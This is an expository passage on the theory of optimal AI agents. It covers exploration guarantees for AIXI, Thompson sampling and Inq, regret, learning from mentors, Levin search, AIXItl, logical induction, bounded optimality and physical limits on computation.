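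This agent is weakly optimal if rewards are discounted by a constant factor with each step. No agent is weakly optimal if its planning horizon grows in proportion to its age, as it does under one of the discounting rules that Lattimore and Hutter studied. To find a hidden reward, such an agent might have to press Down from step 1,000 to step 2,000, and later from step one million to step two million, so exploration would take up a fixed share of its life.

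No computable deterministic policy is even weakly optimal, because the diagonal construction that works against predictors also works against agents. Lattimore and Hutter reply that the construction produces one contrived environment, about as complex as the policy itself, and that the world doesn't generally seem to be adversarial. They add that an environment containing another learning agent might be adversarial, and could lead to an arms race in complexity.

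### Thompson sampling

An agent with the same beliefs as AIXI can explore more by acting on them differently. Thompson sampling, a method from the 1930s for choosing between slot machines, picks one hypothesis at random, weighted by its current probability, and acts as if it were true. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) applies this method to whole environments. The agent draws an environment, follows the best policy for it for one planning horizon, and then draws again.

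In the example with two buttons, suppose the last failed try was at step 100. As time passes, the chance of drawing a world in which the second button already gives a reward rises towards 1/103. The agent will therefore eventually press it again, whereas the agent that maximises expected reward never will.

Leike and colleagues proved that Thompson sampling is optimal in mean in any countable class of environments, including the class of all computable environments. As with AIXI, the agent's predictions about the results of its own behaviour converge to the truth. But this agent might follow the best policy for any environment that keeps some weight, so its predictions must become accurate for all those policies. Suppose the true environment is μ and the agent draws ρ. The best policy for μ is worth about as much in ρ as in μ. The best policy for ρ is worth at least that much in ρ, and about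 as much in μ as in ρ, so the agent does nearly as well as possible in μ by following it.

Thompson sampling isn't strongly optimal, because the agent commits to a policy for a whole planning horizon. In a counterexample from the same paper, a two-step detour might one day lead to a larger reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent one step into a fruitless detour could turn back for a value of 0.45 or carry on for at most 0.405. It always carries on, and it makes infinitely many detours. Leike and colleagues left open whether the method is weakly optimal, though Cohen and colleagues later list it as such.

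The extra exploration can lose a lot of reward. Suppose there are 1,001 slot machines. The first always pays 0.99, one of the others always pays 1, and the rest pay nothing. Over 1,000 steps, an agent that stays with the first machine earns 10 points less than someone who knows the best one. Thompson sampling tries about 500 machines on average before it finds the best one, so it loses about 500 points trying to gain an extra 0.01 per step.

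### A strongly optimal agent

The proof against strong optimality depends on there being a time after which the policy never again chooses Down enough times in a row. A random policy may never reach such a time, because its probability of exploring can tend to zero while it still explores infinitely often. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, used this to construct Inq, the first agent known to be strongly optimal in all computable environments, including random ones.

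Inq usually takes the action that is best by its current beliefs. Sometimes it instead takes a step of an expedition, which is a plan of m steps chosen so that Inq learns as much as possible. The probability of taking such a step is proportional to how much Inq expects the expedition to change its beliefs, up to 1/(m²(m + 1)).

The proof relies on a prior with finite entropy, so Inq has only a finite amount to learn. Its probability of exploring must therefore tend to zero. Since this probability depends on how much Inq would learn from the most informative expedition, there is eventually little left to learn from any plan of a given length. Inq's beliefs are then accurate for every course of action within its planning horizon, so the action that looks best is close to the best.

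Simpler random exploration doesn't work in general. Suppose a button gives a reward only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and an agent explores at step t with probability 1/t. After step 1,000, the chance that it ever explores at one of these steps is about 0.2%.

The theorem assumes that Inq's planning horizon doesn't keep growing, and the researchers suspect that strong optimality is impossible otherwise. Inq is also incomputable, as any strongly optimal agent for this class must be. The theorem doesn't limit how long learning takes. At each step of a particular ten-step expedition, Inq makes a new random choice, with a probability of at most 1/1,100 of following the expedition, so its chance of completing all ten steps through these random choices is at most about 4 in 10³¹.

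Cohen and colleagues tested a simplified Inq on grids where a single cell dispensed rewards. It did about as well as Thompson sampling on a 10×10 grid and better on a 20×20 grid. They think this is because Thompson sampling moved at random whenever it drew a world in which the reward was too far away for its six-step planning.

*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim, 2026) introduced AIQI, an agent that predicts the future reward from each action instead of modelling the environment. Kim proved a version of strong optimality in which the agent's gap from optimal performance eventually stays within a small ε, if its hypotheses contain a grain of truth. Earlier universal agents with optimality proofs all relied on models of the environment.

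### Exploring until ruin

Cohen and colleagues proved in 2020 that strongly optimal agents end up destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1. The proof relies on their No Heaven assumption, which is that the true environment offers no way to earn close to the maximum reward forever.

The main step shows that a strongly optimal agent must try every computable plan infinitely often in every recognisable kind of situation that keeps recurring. Suppose the agent carries out a plan in one such situation seven times and then never again. Some computable environment matches the true one until the eighth try, then gives the maximum reward forever. The agent would never discover this, so it would always fall short of the best possible value in that environment. It must therefore make the eighth try, and by the same argument the ninth, and so on.

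If one of these plans has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the chance of surviving 500 tries is at most about 0.7%, and it approaches zero as the tries continue. The agent can avoid near-certain destruction only if the opportunities for it eventually run out. Cohen and colleagues call this loss of opportunities incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world would have to lose much of its freedom before it could no longer destroy itself. They compare it to psychiatric hospitals, where staff know that a patient can do harm with a pen.

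A similar theorem covers weakly optimal agents when the opportunities take up a lasting share of the agent's time. Thompson sampling and Inq have the same problem even without the No Heaven assumption. Leike and colleagues had already remarked that an asymptotically optimal agent must explore every trap in case it contains treasure.

The theorem is less alarming than its title in some respects. It gives no date for the agent's ruin, which could be extremely far off. Incapacitation can also be harmless, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge for a chess program that has no means of destroying itself. The theorem also assumes that the agent can't rule out any computable environment in advance. One of the researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and sensibly never tested it, but an agent that never tests such possibilities isn't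 asymptotically optimal.

Cohen and colleagues therefore think AIXI may reasonably decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk. But its caution depends on its prior, and under the dogmatic prior it avoids even harmless actions.

### How much an agent loses by a given time

An agent's regret after m steps is the highest expected total reward that any policy could have earned from the start, minus the expected total reward of the agent's policy. If each press of Left gives a reward of 0.5 and the agent enters the trap by pressing Right on the first step, its regret is 500 after 1,000 steps and 500,000 after a million, although its gap is 0 throughout.

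An algorithm has sublinear regret if its average regret per step tends to zero. No algorithm can guarantee this when traps are possible. Consider the two worlds described earlier, one where Left is the trap and one where Right is. In at least one of them, the agent has at least a 50% chance of falling into the trap, so its expected regret is at least 0.25 per step forever.

One solution is to assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes. Suppose one agent follows the best policy throughout, while another follows even the worst policy until step t and then switches to the best one. Leike and colleagues call an environment recoverable if the difference between the rewards the two agents can expect from then on tends to zero as t grows. In such an environment, any agent that is optimal in mean has sublinear regret, provided that its discounting is regular and its planning horizon grows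 more slowly than the number of steps it has taken. Thompson sampling is optimal in mean, so it has sublinear regret under these conditions.

With a constant discount factor such as 0.9, recoverability is a very strong assumption, because the planning horizon stays fixed and the agent has to recover faster and faster. If the planning horizon keeps growing, the assumption holds in any environment with finitely many states in which the agent can always find its way back.

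Sublinear regret still guarantees only what happens in the limit. A regret of T divided by the base-10 logarithm of T is sublinear, but after a billion steps it is still 11% of the maximum total reward. Guaranteeing a specific rate requires a narrower class of environments. With K slot machines and T steps, the lowest regret that an algorithm can guarantee grows roughly as √(KT). The table compares this rate for ten machines, ignoring constant factors, with the regret of an agent that earns nothing for its first billion steps and then plays perfectly. Both agents are strongly optimal if the one with the √(KT) rate also settles on the best machine.

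| Steps | Regret of √(10T) | Share of the maximum reward | Share lost by the late starter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 100% |
| 1 million | 3,162 | 0.3% | 100% |
| 1 billion | 100,000 | 0.01% | 100% |

Larger environments take longer to learn. With S states, A actions and up to about D steps needed to get from any state to any other, the worst-case regret after T steps grows at least as √(DSAT). For 100 states, 10 actions and journeys of 20 steps, this bound is about 14% of the maximum after a million steps and 1.4% after 100 million, again ignoring constants. A trap would make some journeys impossible, so D would be infinite.

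Regret can grow more slowly in any one environment than in the worst case. *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) concerns algorithms whose regret after T steps grows as a constant times log T in environments where every state can be reached from every other. If the constant were 100, the regret would be about 1,400 after a million steps and only 2,100 after a billion. One difficulty is that travelling between two equally good places may earn no reward, so an agent that keeps checking both loses reward on each trip.

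### Asking a mentor

Where some mistakes are permanent, an agent can leave dangerous exploration to someone who knows the environment better. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which sometimes lets a mentor choose its actions, more often when it expects to learn more. In the limit, Mentee earns at least as much reward as the mentor would and stops asking for help. The mentor need not be an expert, but we must be able to trust them not to cause a disaster. This guarantee also doesn't limit how long Mentee takes to reach that level. Cohen and colleagues report that an agent designed by Kosoy, which copies only actions it has seen the mentor take, has finite total regret in environments with finitely many visible states. This result requires that the mentor always has some chance of choosing the best action.

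Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, treat each reward as the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, so the overall chance of survival is the product of the rewards. An agent with a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe in each round has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds and a 0.005% chance of surviving 10,000. They found that, in general, an algorithm must either keep asking a mentor for help forever or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an algorithm could learn if catastrophes were impossible, both the regret and the rate of questions can tend to zero.

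*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach to environments with infinitely many states, where mistakes can be permanent. The agent applies what it learns in one state to similar ones, and both its total regret and the number of questions it asks grow more slowly than time. Plaut and colleagues suggest that this may be the first proof that an agent can earn high rewards and become self-sufficient in an unknown, high-stakes environment where it can't start over. The proof requires a mentor and a useful measure of similarity between states, and AIXI and Inq have neither.

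Without a mentor, an agent can plan for the worst case, though it will miss some opportunities. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) tests this on slot machines that may contain a trap. The infra-Bayesian agent doesn't assign a probability to the world being risky, and judges each action by its value in the worst case. Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 0.5 per step, and an untried one gives 0.7 in a safe world but leads to 0 forever in a risky one. A Bayesian agent that thinks the risk is 10% values the untried action at 0.63 and takes it. The infra-Bayesian agent values it at 0 and takes the safe action. This avoids the trap in a risky world, but loses 0.2 per step forever in a safe one, so the agent isn't asymptotically optimal.

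## What is optimal for a machine with finite computing power

The guarantees for AIXI, Thompson sampling and Inq are about the reward an agent loses and don't account for the time it spends computing each action. Hutter gives the example of a message encrypted with a public key. AIXI needs to learn very little to read it, because a short program can factor the key and decode the message. That program would take impractically long to run, but AIXI has no limit on computing time.

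Researchers have tried to define what is optimal when computation is limited. Some have designed methods that search through all programs in an order that limits wasted time. Others judge a reasoner's beliefs about mathematics by whether a fast program could profit from its errors, and still others ask which program does best on a particular machine.

### Levin search

Some problems have answers that are hard to find but easy to check. Finding the prime factors of 8,633 takes some work, but anyone can quickly confirm that 89 × 97 is right. In 1973, the computer scientist Leonid Levin published a general method for such problems. His method is slower than the best program by at most a constant factor, even if nobody knows what that program is.

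Levin search runs all programs side by side and checks their outputs. A program of l bits gets a share of 2^(−l) of the computing time. Like the weights in the universal prior, these shares add up to no more than 1. One version works in phases. In phase i, it runs each program of fewer than i bits from the beginning for 2^(i−l) steps. The search stops at the first correct answer.

Suppose a 10-bit program finds the factors of 8,633, and running it and checking the answer takes 50 steps. The program gets only 32 steps in phase 15, but in phase 16 it gets 64 and succeeds. Phase i takes at most 2ⁱ steps, so all 16 phases together take at most about 131,000. In general, if a program of l bits needs t steps, the search takes on the order of 2^l · t steps, and in this example 2^l · t is 51,200.

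Each extra bit in a program doubles the number of steps the search takes to complete it, so a long program has to be much faster than a short one to succeed first. If a 10-bit program runs for a million steps, the search takes about 1 billion steps in total to complete it. A 25-bit program that runs for only 50 steps takes the search about 1.7 billion, although the program is 20,000 times faster.

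The factor 2^l doesn't depend on the size of the problem. If the best program for factoring n-digit numbers takes n³ steps, Levin search takes at most a constant times n³ steps, provided checking is quick. Computer scientists usually ignore constants when they compare how running times grow, and by that standard Levin search is optimal.

But if the best program is 100 bits long, about as many as 12 characters of text, the constant is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A problem that the program solves in one second could take Levin search 4 × 10²² years. Genewein and colleagues report that the compute used for the largest AI training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the last decade. Even if physics allowed that growth to continue, it would take 50 years to offset the constant, and another 50 years for a 200-bit program.

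Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, points out that an even cruder search is optimal in the same sense. It lists all programs, runs the first on every second step, the second on every second remaining step, and so on. Levin search is on this list. If it is number k, the crude search takes at most about 2^k times as long as Levin search, and this factor is also a constant. If k is 1,000, the constant is about 10³⁰¹.

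Levin search isn't always useless. Hutter cites successful applications to some rather difficult machine-learning problems, despite the large factor.

### An algorithm within a factor of five of the fastest

For many problems, such as finding the best chess move, answers can't be checked quickly. Hutter's algorithm therefore requires a proof that a program is correct, instead of checking each answer. As *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) explains, the main idea is to search through proofs instead of programs.

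The algorithm starts with any correct method for the problem, however slow, and divides its computing time among three processes. The first gets 10% of the time and searches all possible proofs in a formal system for those showing that some program p always gives the same output as the original method and takes at most t(x) steps on input x. The second also gets 10% and calculates these time limits for the current input. The third gets 80% and runs the program with the lowest time limit found so far. It runs the program for 1 step, then restarts it for 2 steps, then 4, then 8, and switches whenever a program with a lower limit is found.

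For any program p with such a proof, the total running time is at most

5 · t(x) + d · (time needed to calculate t(x)) + c

Restarting with doubled limits can waste up to three-quarters of the steps, which gives a factor of 4. The third process gets only 80% of the time, which raises the factor to 5. The constants d and c depend on p and its proof, but not on the input x.

Hutter's example is multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers. The standard method takes about 2n³ steps. If a method taking about n² log n steps exists and has a suitable proof, Hutter's algorithm would take at most about five times as long as that method for large enough n, even if no one had discovered that method.

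The constant c is roughly 40 · 2^(L+1) · L², where L is the length of the proof in bits. If L is 1,000, which is very short for a formal proof, c is about 10³⁰⁹ steps. The standard method takes fewer steps than this for tables with up to about 10¹⁰³ rows. For any table that anyone could store, Hutter's algorithm would therefore finish before it was guaranteed to find the better method. It would normally run the standard method, up to five times more slowly because of restarts and time spent on proofs.

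Hutter makes the same point about constants, noting that the usual notation does not distinguish a constant of 10⁴² from a constant of 1. He asks whether searching for the asymptotically fastest programs typically leads to programs that are slow on inputs of practical size. His examples suggest it does, though he adds that this may be due to "our inability to do better".

The guarantee also covers only programs with proofs. Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that some problems have no fastest program, because for every program that solves them there is a faster one. Hutter's algorithm avoids this difficulty by ignoring programs that nobody can prove correct, so an unproved program could be faster than Hutter's by any margin.

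### AIXItl

Hutter used a similar search to construct AIXItl, a computable relative of AIXI. It considers programs of up to l bits that take at most t computation steps to choose each action. Each program must also output an estimate of the reward it will earn. AIXItl first searches all proofs up to a chosen length and keeps only the programs proven never to overestimate their expected reward under the universal prior. To choose each action, it runs the remaining programs and takes the action recommended by the one with the highest estimate. If a program runs out of time, its estimate counts as 0.

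Suppose one program recommends Left and justifies a claim that it will earn a reward of 0.3, while another recommends Right and justifies a claim of 0.6. A third recommends Left and would earn 0.9, but it can justify a claim of only 0.1. AIXItl chooses Right because that recommendation has the highest justified claim. Hutter proved that no program within the limits can make a higher justified claim than AIXItl, but one might still earn a higher reward. KataGo, for instance, plays superb Go without any proof of how often it will win.

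Hutter doubts that very capable programs could choose good actions without any justification. But he accepts that they might not be able to turn that justification into a reward estimate in a reasonable time. Another problem is that AIXItl can switch programs at every step, so a program may have to continue another program's plan. Hutter compares this to taking over another player's chess game halfway through.

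AIXItl needs about 2^l · t steps for each action. For programs of up to one megabyte, the factor 2^l has about 2.4 million digits. Before its first action, AIXItl also has to check the proofs, which usually takes even longer because proofs tend to be longer than the programs they concern.

In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, which applies the search for proofs to its own code. It rewrites itself, including the part that searches for proofs, once it has proved that the rewrite is worth more than continuing the search. It could start by running AIXItl. The machine has to ignore any improvement whose value it can't prove, and by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, some true statements have no proof in its formal system. Nobody has built a complete version.

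### Beliefs about unproved mathematics

A search for proofs gives no guidance until it finds one. If we had to bet on whether a very distant digit of π is a 7, a probability of 10% would seem reasonable, although the definition of π already determines the answer. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow that 10%. If the digit is a 7, that follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2, as every mathematical truth does. A claim must be at least as probable as anything that implies it, so a perfect Bayesian, who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2, would have to be certain of the digit too.

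*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and improves them over time. The paper treats these probabilities as market prices. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true, so a price of 10 cents means a probability of 10%. Each day, a slow process publishes more theorems, and the market sets new prices.

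Traders try to profit from mistakes in the prices. Each trader must be an efficient program, meaning the time it takes to choose its trades on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. To value a trader's holdings, we consider every way of calling sentences true or false that the published theorems don't yet rule out. A trader exploits the market if these values never fall below some fixed loss but have no upper limit. A logical inductor is a market that no efficient trader can exploit.

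Suppose a share that pays $1 if a certain digit of π is even costs 20 cents, and a share that pays $1 if the digit is odd costs 30 cents. A trader who buys one of each spends 50 cents and is sure to receive $1, even if nobody ever calculates the digit. If the same mispricing occurred with a new digit every day, the trader could earn an unlimited amount. The prices of such pairs must therefore eventually add up to about $1.

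The algorithm has to choose prices that account for how the traders will react to them. Garrabrant and colleagues require each trader's orders to change continuously with the prices, so a trader that buys at 20 cents and sells at 60 does neither at some price in between. Roughly, the algorithm combines more and more traders into a single one and looks for prices at which this combined trader doesn't trade.

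### The price of a distant digit of π

Garrabrant and colleagues consider a list of claims in which the nth claim is that a particular digit of π is a 7. The digits' positions grow so quickly that nobody could write out the fourth position in full. Each claim is easy to state, but checking it takes far longer than n days.

Suppose the price of the nth claim on day n keeps returning to 15 cents. A trader could then sell one share at a time. If one claim in ten is true, 1,000 sales bring in $150 and cost about $100 in payouts. To limit its losses, the trader must wait for some earlier bets to be settled before making more, but it can wait as long as necessary. It could therefore make an unlimited profit, so the price can't keep returning to 15 cents.

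Garrabrant and colleagues proved that the price of the nth claim on day n tends to 10 cents if the digits look random to efficient traders, meaning that no such trader can pick out an endless series of these claims in which more or less than 10% are true. Nobody has proved that the digits of π meet this condition. The price of each individual claim eventually moves to $0 or $1, once there has been time to compute the answer.

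### Which guarantees hold only in the limit

Every price in a logical inductor converges. The prices of theorems tend to $1, those of disprovable sentences tend to $0, and the limiting prices obey the laws of probability. But a market can get theorems right in the limit simply by pricing each sentence at $0 until it is proved and at $1 afterwards.

Pricing sentences correctly long before their proofs appear is harder. Suppose a program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but no general proof of this exists. Running the program on input n proves the nth case, that its output there is 0, 1 or 2, but this may take far more than n days. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that the price a logical inductor gives the nth case on day n still converges to $1 as n grows.

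The theorem doesn't limit how large N can be. N also varies between lists of sentences, so at any given time the market may still be badly wrong about lists whose pattern it has not yet learned. Garrabrant and colleagues write that their algorithm has "poor convergence bounds" and call it impractical.

As with Solomonoff's predictions, no program can determine in general when the price of a sentence has settled. A diagonal construction again shows why. Suppose a program could name, for any sentence, a day on which the price was within 25 cents of its limit. We could then write a program Q that looks up the price of the sentence "Q outputs 0" on that day, and outputs 1 if the price is above 50 cents and 0 otherwise. The sentence is then false if its price was above 50 cents and true otherwise, so the price that day was at least 50 cents from its limit, which contradicts the assumption.

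Even reasonable prices can look wrong for a very long time. Suppose claims come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and the claims in a block are either all true or all false, depending on whether a certain distant digit of π is even. If nobody can predict the digit, 50 cents is the right price for each claim. But if a block of a billion claims turns out to be true, the market will have given 50% to a billion true claims in a row. The share of 50-cent claims that are true never settles down, and is only guaranteed to keep returning close to 50%.

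### The best program for a particular machine

A logical inductor doesn't decide which questions to work on, or when to stop and act. A chess program has to decide both, because if it searched every line of play to the end, it would find the right move but run out of time and lose.

In 1971, I. J. Good proposed that a rational agent should take into account the time and computation that thinking takes. But working out how much to think about a decision also takes thought, and may be harder than the original decision. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) avoids this problem by scoring whole programs on their performance, so if a program spends too long deciding what to think about, its score already reflects the delay.

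The definition of bounded optimality starts with a particular machine, a set of environments and their probabilities, and a way of scoring what happens. A program is bounded-optimal if no program the machine can run has a higher expected score. A machine with finite memory can hold only finitely many programs, so at least one of them must be bounded-optimal.

An example adapted from Russell and Subramanian shows how the best program can differ from the ideal one. A machine has three procedures for choosing an answer. The quick one takes 2 seconds and its answer is worth 0.3, the medium one takes 5 seconds and is worth 0.5, and the slow one takes 7 seconds and is worth 0.7. A deadline is equally likely to arrive at any moment between 0 and 10 seconds. When it arrives, the machine gives the best answer it has finished, or scores 0 if it has none.

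With unlimited speed, the ideal program runs the slow procedure, whose answer is worth 0.7. On the actual machine, this procedure succeeds only if the deadline comes after 7 seconds, which has probability 0.3, so its expected score is 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21. Running the quick procedure and then the medium one gives an answer worth 0.3 if the deadline falls between 2 and 7 seconds, and 0.5 if it comes later. The expected score is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.30.

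| Program | Expected score | Expected score on a machine twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Quick | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Medium | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Slow | 0.21 | 0.455 |
| Quick, then medium | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Quick, then slow | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| Medium, then slow | 0.25 | 0.455 |
| All three in order | 0.30 | 0.46 |

No program does better than one that runs the quick procedure and then the medium one. Adding the slow procedure changes nothing, because it would finish after 14 seconds. The ideal uses the slow procedure, but the best program never gets an answer from it, so the best program is not a shortened version of the ideal. On a machine twice as fast, the best program skips the medium procedure.

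Russell and Subramanian simulated a similar choice for a machine that reads postcodes on letters arriving at unpredictable times. At the most favourable arrival rate, the best sequence of neural networks scored about 7% higher than the best single network, with no extra computing power.

Limits on computation can also change which behaviour is stable among several agents. In a prisoner's dilemma with a known number of rounds, players with unlimited computing power who care only about their own points always defect. They defect in the last round because nothing follows it. Since the last round is then settled, they have no reason to cooperate in the one before it, and so on back to the first. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem by Abraham Neyman that players with limited memory can instead reach an equilibrium in which they mostly cooperate. This holds if the number of states each player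 can be in grows less than exponentially with the number of rounds.

### A weaker version that allows a faster machine

Finding the exact best program is usually too difficult, so Russell and Subramanian also define asymptotic bounded optimality. A program has this property if there is a constant k such that, on a machine k times faster, it does at least as well as any other program does on the original machine. The comparison uses the worst case at each level of environment complexity and needs to hold only above some level.

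This makes it possible to prepare for unknown deadlines. Russell and Subramanian take the best programs for deadlines of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds, and so on, and run them one after another. In the example, the machine does nothing, then runs the quick procedure twice, then the slow one. On a machine four times as fast, the first quick answer arrives after half a second and the slow one after 2.75 seconds. The best program on the original machine gives its quick answer after 2 seconds and its medium answer after 7, so it never has a better answer than the faster machine.

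A factor of 4 is small compared with Levin search's 2^l because someone has already supplied the best program for each deadline, so the extra speed only makes up for not knowing when the deadline will come. But the definition allows *k* to be any size, so a program can qualify even if it needs a machine 10³⁰ times faster. Russell and Subramanian say they would be happy with an asymptotically optimal program "unless *k* were enormous".

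### Resource-rational analysis in psychology

Herbert Simon argued from the 1950s onward that people have too little time and computing power to find the best option, and often stop at one that is good enough. Psychologists such as Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths later combined this observation with bounded optimality in an approach called resource-rational analysis. They start with the mental operations available to a person and the time and effort each one takes. They then work out which way of using those operations gives the best result after subtracting the time and effort, and compare this with what people do.

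One application is anchoring, the tendency for people's estimates to stay too close to whatever number they started from. Suppose someone's first guess is 20 too low, they lose one point for every unit of error, and each step of further thought halves the error but deducts two points. The first three steps save 10, 5 and 2.5 points, so they are worth taking. The fourth would save only 1.25, so the person should stop with an estimate that is still 2.5 too low, and therefore biased towards the starting number.

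If each step takes away six points instead, the person should stop after one step, with an error of 10. A researcher who can choose the penalty per step after seeing the data can therefore make many different errors look optimal. The explanation is much stronger if the researcher measures the penalty separately, or uses it to predict how people will behave when the stakes or the time available change.

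### Why the best program is hard to find

Russell and Subramanian consider a computer playing tournament chess with 8 megabytes of program memory. The number of programs that fit in this memory has about 20 million digits. At least one of these programs has the highest expected score against a given group of opponents, but nobody could find it by testing them all. Their definition of an optimal program doesn't count the computation needed for this search, because it assumes that a designer has already chosen the program.

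The search is much easier when the programs have a simple structure. With 40 procedures whose running times are 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 40 seconds, there are about a trillion ways to choose some of them and put them in order of quality. Russell and Subramanian's algorithm builds the best sequence from the best shorter ones, which takes on the order of a million steps. But few interesting problems reduce to choosing from a short list of procedures with known qualities and running times.

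If the qualities of the procedures are unknown, a designer can estimate them from examples. Russell and Subramanian proved that if the learned procedures are within 0.01 of the best ones with the same running times, and the estimates of their quality are also within 0.01, the resulting program's score is within 0.03 of the best possible. This assumes that the learning happens before the machine starts work, in an environment that doesn't change. If the agent itself has to learn and its program is too small for everything it will encounter, there may be no lasting best program, and the agent would have to keep rewriting its program as the old one became obsolete.

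## What physics allows a mind to compute and predict

A bounded-optimal program is the best one for a particular machine, so its performance depends on the machine. Physics sets limits on every machine's energy use, speed and memory. These limits don't depend on any definition of intelligence, but each assumes something about how the machine works.

### The energy cost of erasing a bit

In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit releases at least k_BT ln 2 of energy as heat, where T is the temperature in kelvin and k_B is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one watt of power could erase at most about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits a second. Reilly and Lloyd (2025), in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, estimate that a modern transistor uses about 10⁻¹⁶ joules per operation,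 or about 35,000 times the room-temperature minimum.

Erasing a bit sets it to 0 whatever it was before, so two possible states of the memory become one. But the laws of physics never turn two different states of an isolated system into the same state. The difference between the two states must therefore remain somewhere outside the memory, usually in the random motion of molecules, which is heat.

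Landauer's limit applies only to operations that lose information. Flipping a bit loses none, because flipping it again restores the original. In 1973, Charles Bennett showed that a machine can carry out any computation using only reversible operations, so in principle a joule could power any number of operations.

Errors bring back some of the energy use. If each operation goes wrong with a small probability ε, error correction has to get rid of about ε log₂(1/ε) bits per operation. With one error in a million operations, that is about one bit for every 50,000 operations. Reilly and Lloyd conclude that even a reversible computer has to use energy in proportion to the length of its computation.

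### How fast a kilogram of matter can compute

Quantum mechanics also limits speed. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a system with average energy E needs at least πħ/2E seconds to change into a state fully distinguishable from its current one, where ħ is Planck's reduced constant, 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule seconds. Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* treats each logical operation as such a change, which gives a maximum of 2E/πħ operations per second. Splitting the energy among many processors slows each one and leaves the total unchanged. One kilogram of matter has an energy of mc², or 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, so its limit is 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second.

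Hans-Joachim Bremermann proposed a similar limit in the 1960s. His formula, mc²/h with h = 2πħ, gives 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second for a kilogram, exactly a quarter of Lloyd's figure. Physicists have largely disputed his derivation, according to the review *Quantum speed limits* (2017), and Lloyd reports the criticism that it misinterprets the energy-time uncertainty relation.

The table compares these limits with existing computers and the brain. Reilly and Lloyd give the figure for the world's computers, and Hutter cites the figure for the brain. El Capitan, an American supercomputer, led the TOP500 ranking in 2025. The comparison is rough because the figures for existing computers and the brain count arithmetic operations, each of which takes many logical operations.

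| System | Operations per second |
|---|---|
| Human brain | 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ |
| El Capitan | just under 2 × 10¹⁸ |
| All the world's electronic computers | about 10²¹ |
| One kilogram of ordinary matter, one bit per atomic nucleus | about 10⁴⁰ |
| One kilogram, Bremermann's limit | 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ |
| One kilogram, Lloyd's limit | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ |

Lloyd's limit assumes that all the machine's mass becomes energy it can use for logic. A one-litre computer of this kind would have a temperature of about 600 million kelvin, and Lloyd compares its memory to a thermonuclear explosion. Even at one error per ten billion operations, removing the errors would require 4 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly the power output of the Sun. The less extreme figure for ordinary matter is based on about 10²⁵ nuclei, each storing a bit that natural electromagnetic forces flip about 10¹⁵ times a second.

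Lloyd's limit also assumes that each operation takes the computer to a state fully distinguishable from the previous one. Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, describes a quantum computer whose internal clock is in many positions at once. Successive states overlap so much that the computation passes through only about three fully distinguishable states, however many operations it contains. It therefore takes about the minimum time the theorem allows for flipping a single bit, but a longer computation needs a larger clock. Jordan concludes that energy alone doesn't limit speed, and that a limit requires further assumptions, such as a maximum density of information and a maximum speed for signals.

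Gravity may lower the limit. For the same kilogram, *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* derives a bound a thousand times stricter than Lloyd's for parallel computation and a billion times stricter for serial computation, in which each step starts only after the previous one finishes.

### Memory and the speed of light

Jacob Bekenstein found a limit on how much information a region of space can hold. A sphere of radius R containing energy E can store at most 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits, where c is the speed of light. For a kilogram in a litre, the limit is about 1.6 × 10⁴² bits. Lloyd's estimate for the same kilogram converted into radiation is much lower, at 2.1 × 10³¹ bits.

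A black hole reaches Bekenstein's bound exactly, but its radius is so small for its mass that the bound is low. A kilogram compressed into a black hole would have a radius of 1.5 × 10⁻²⁷ metres and store 3.8 × 10¹⁶ bits, or about 5,000 terabytes.

The speed of light limits how well the parts of a large computer can work together. In the time a signal takes to cross Lloyd's one-litre machine, each bit can flip about ten billion times, so the machine has to work on many nearly separate calculations at once. A signal would take at least 0.04 seconds to cross a computer the size of the Earth, however fast its components were. Getting information in and out can also be slow. Reading 10²³ bits one after another at 10¹² bits a second would take over 3,000 years.

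### Perfect chess and perfect Go

*Computational capacity of the universe*, by Lloyd, gives an estimate we can use to test Hutter's suspicion that the universe has room for perfect chess but probably not for perfect Go. Lloyd multiplies the density of matter by the volume light could have crossed since the Big Bang, then applies the quantum speed limit to the resulting energy. All the matter in this volume could have carried out about 10¹²⁰ operations so far, on about 10⁹⁰ bits. If gravity can also store information, the number of bits rises to 10¹²⁰, though Lloyd warns that a proper calculation needs a quantum theory of gravity, which nobody has.

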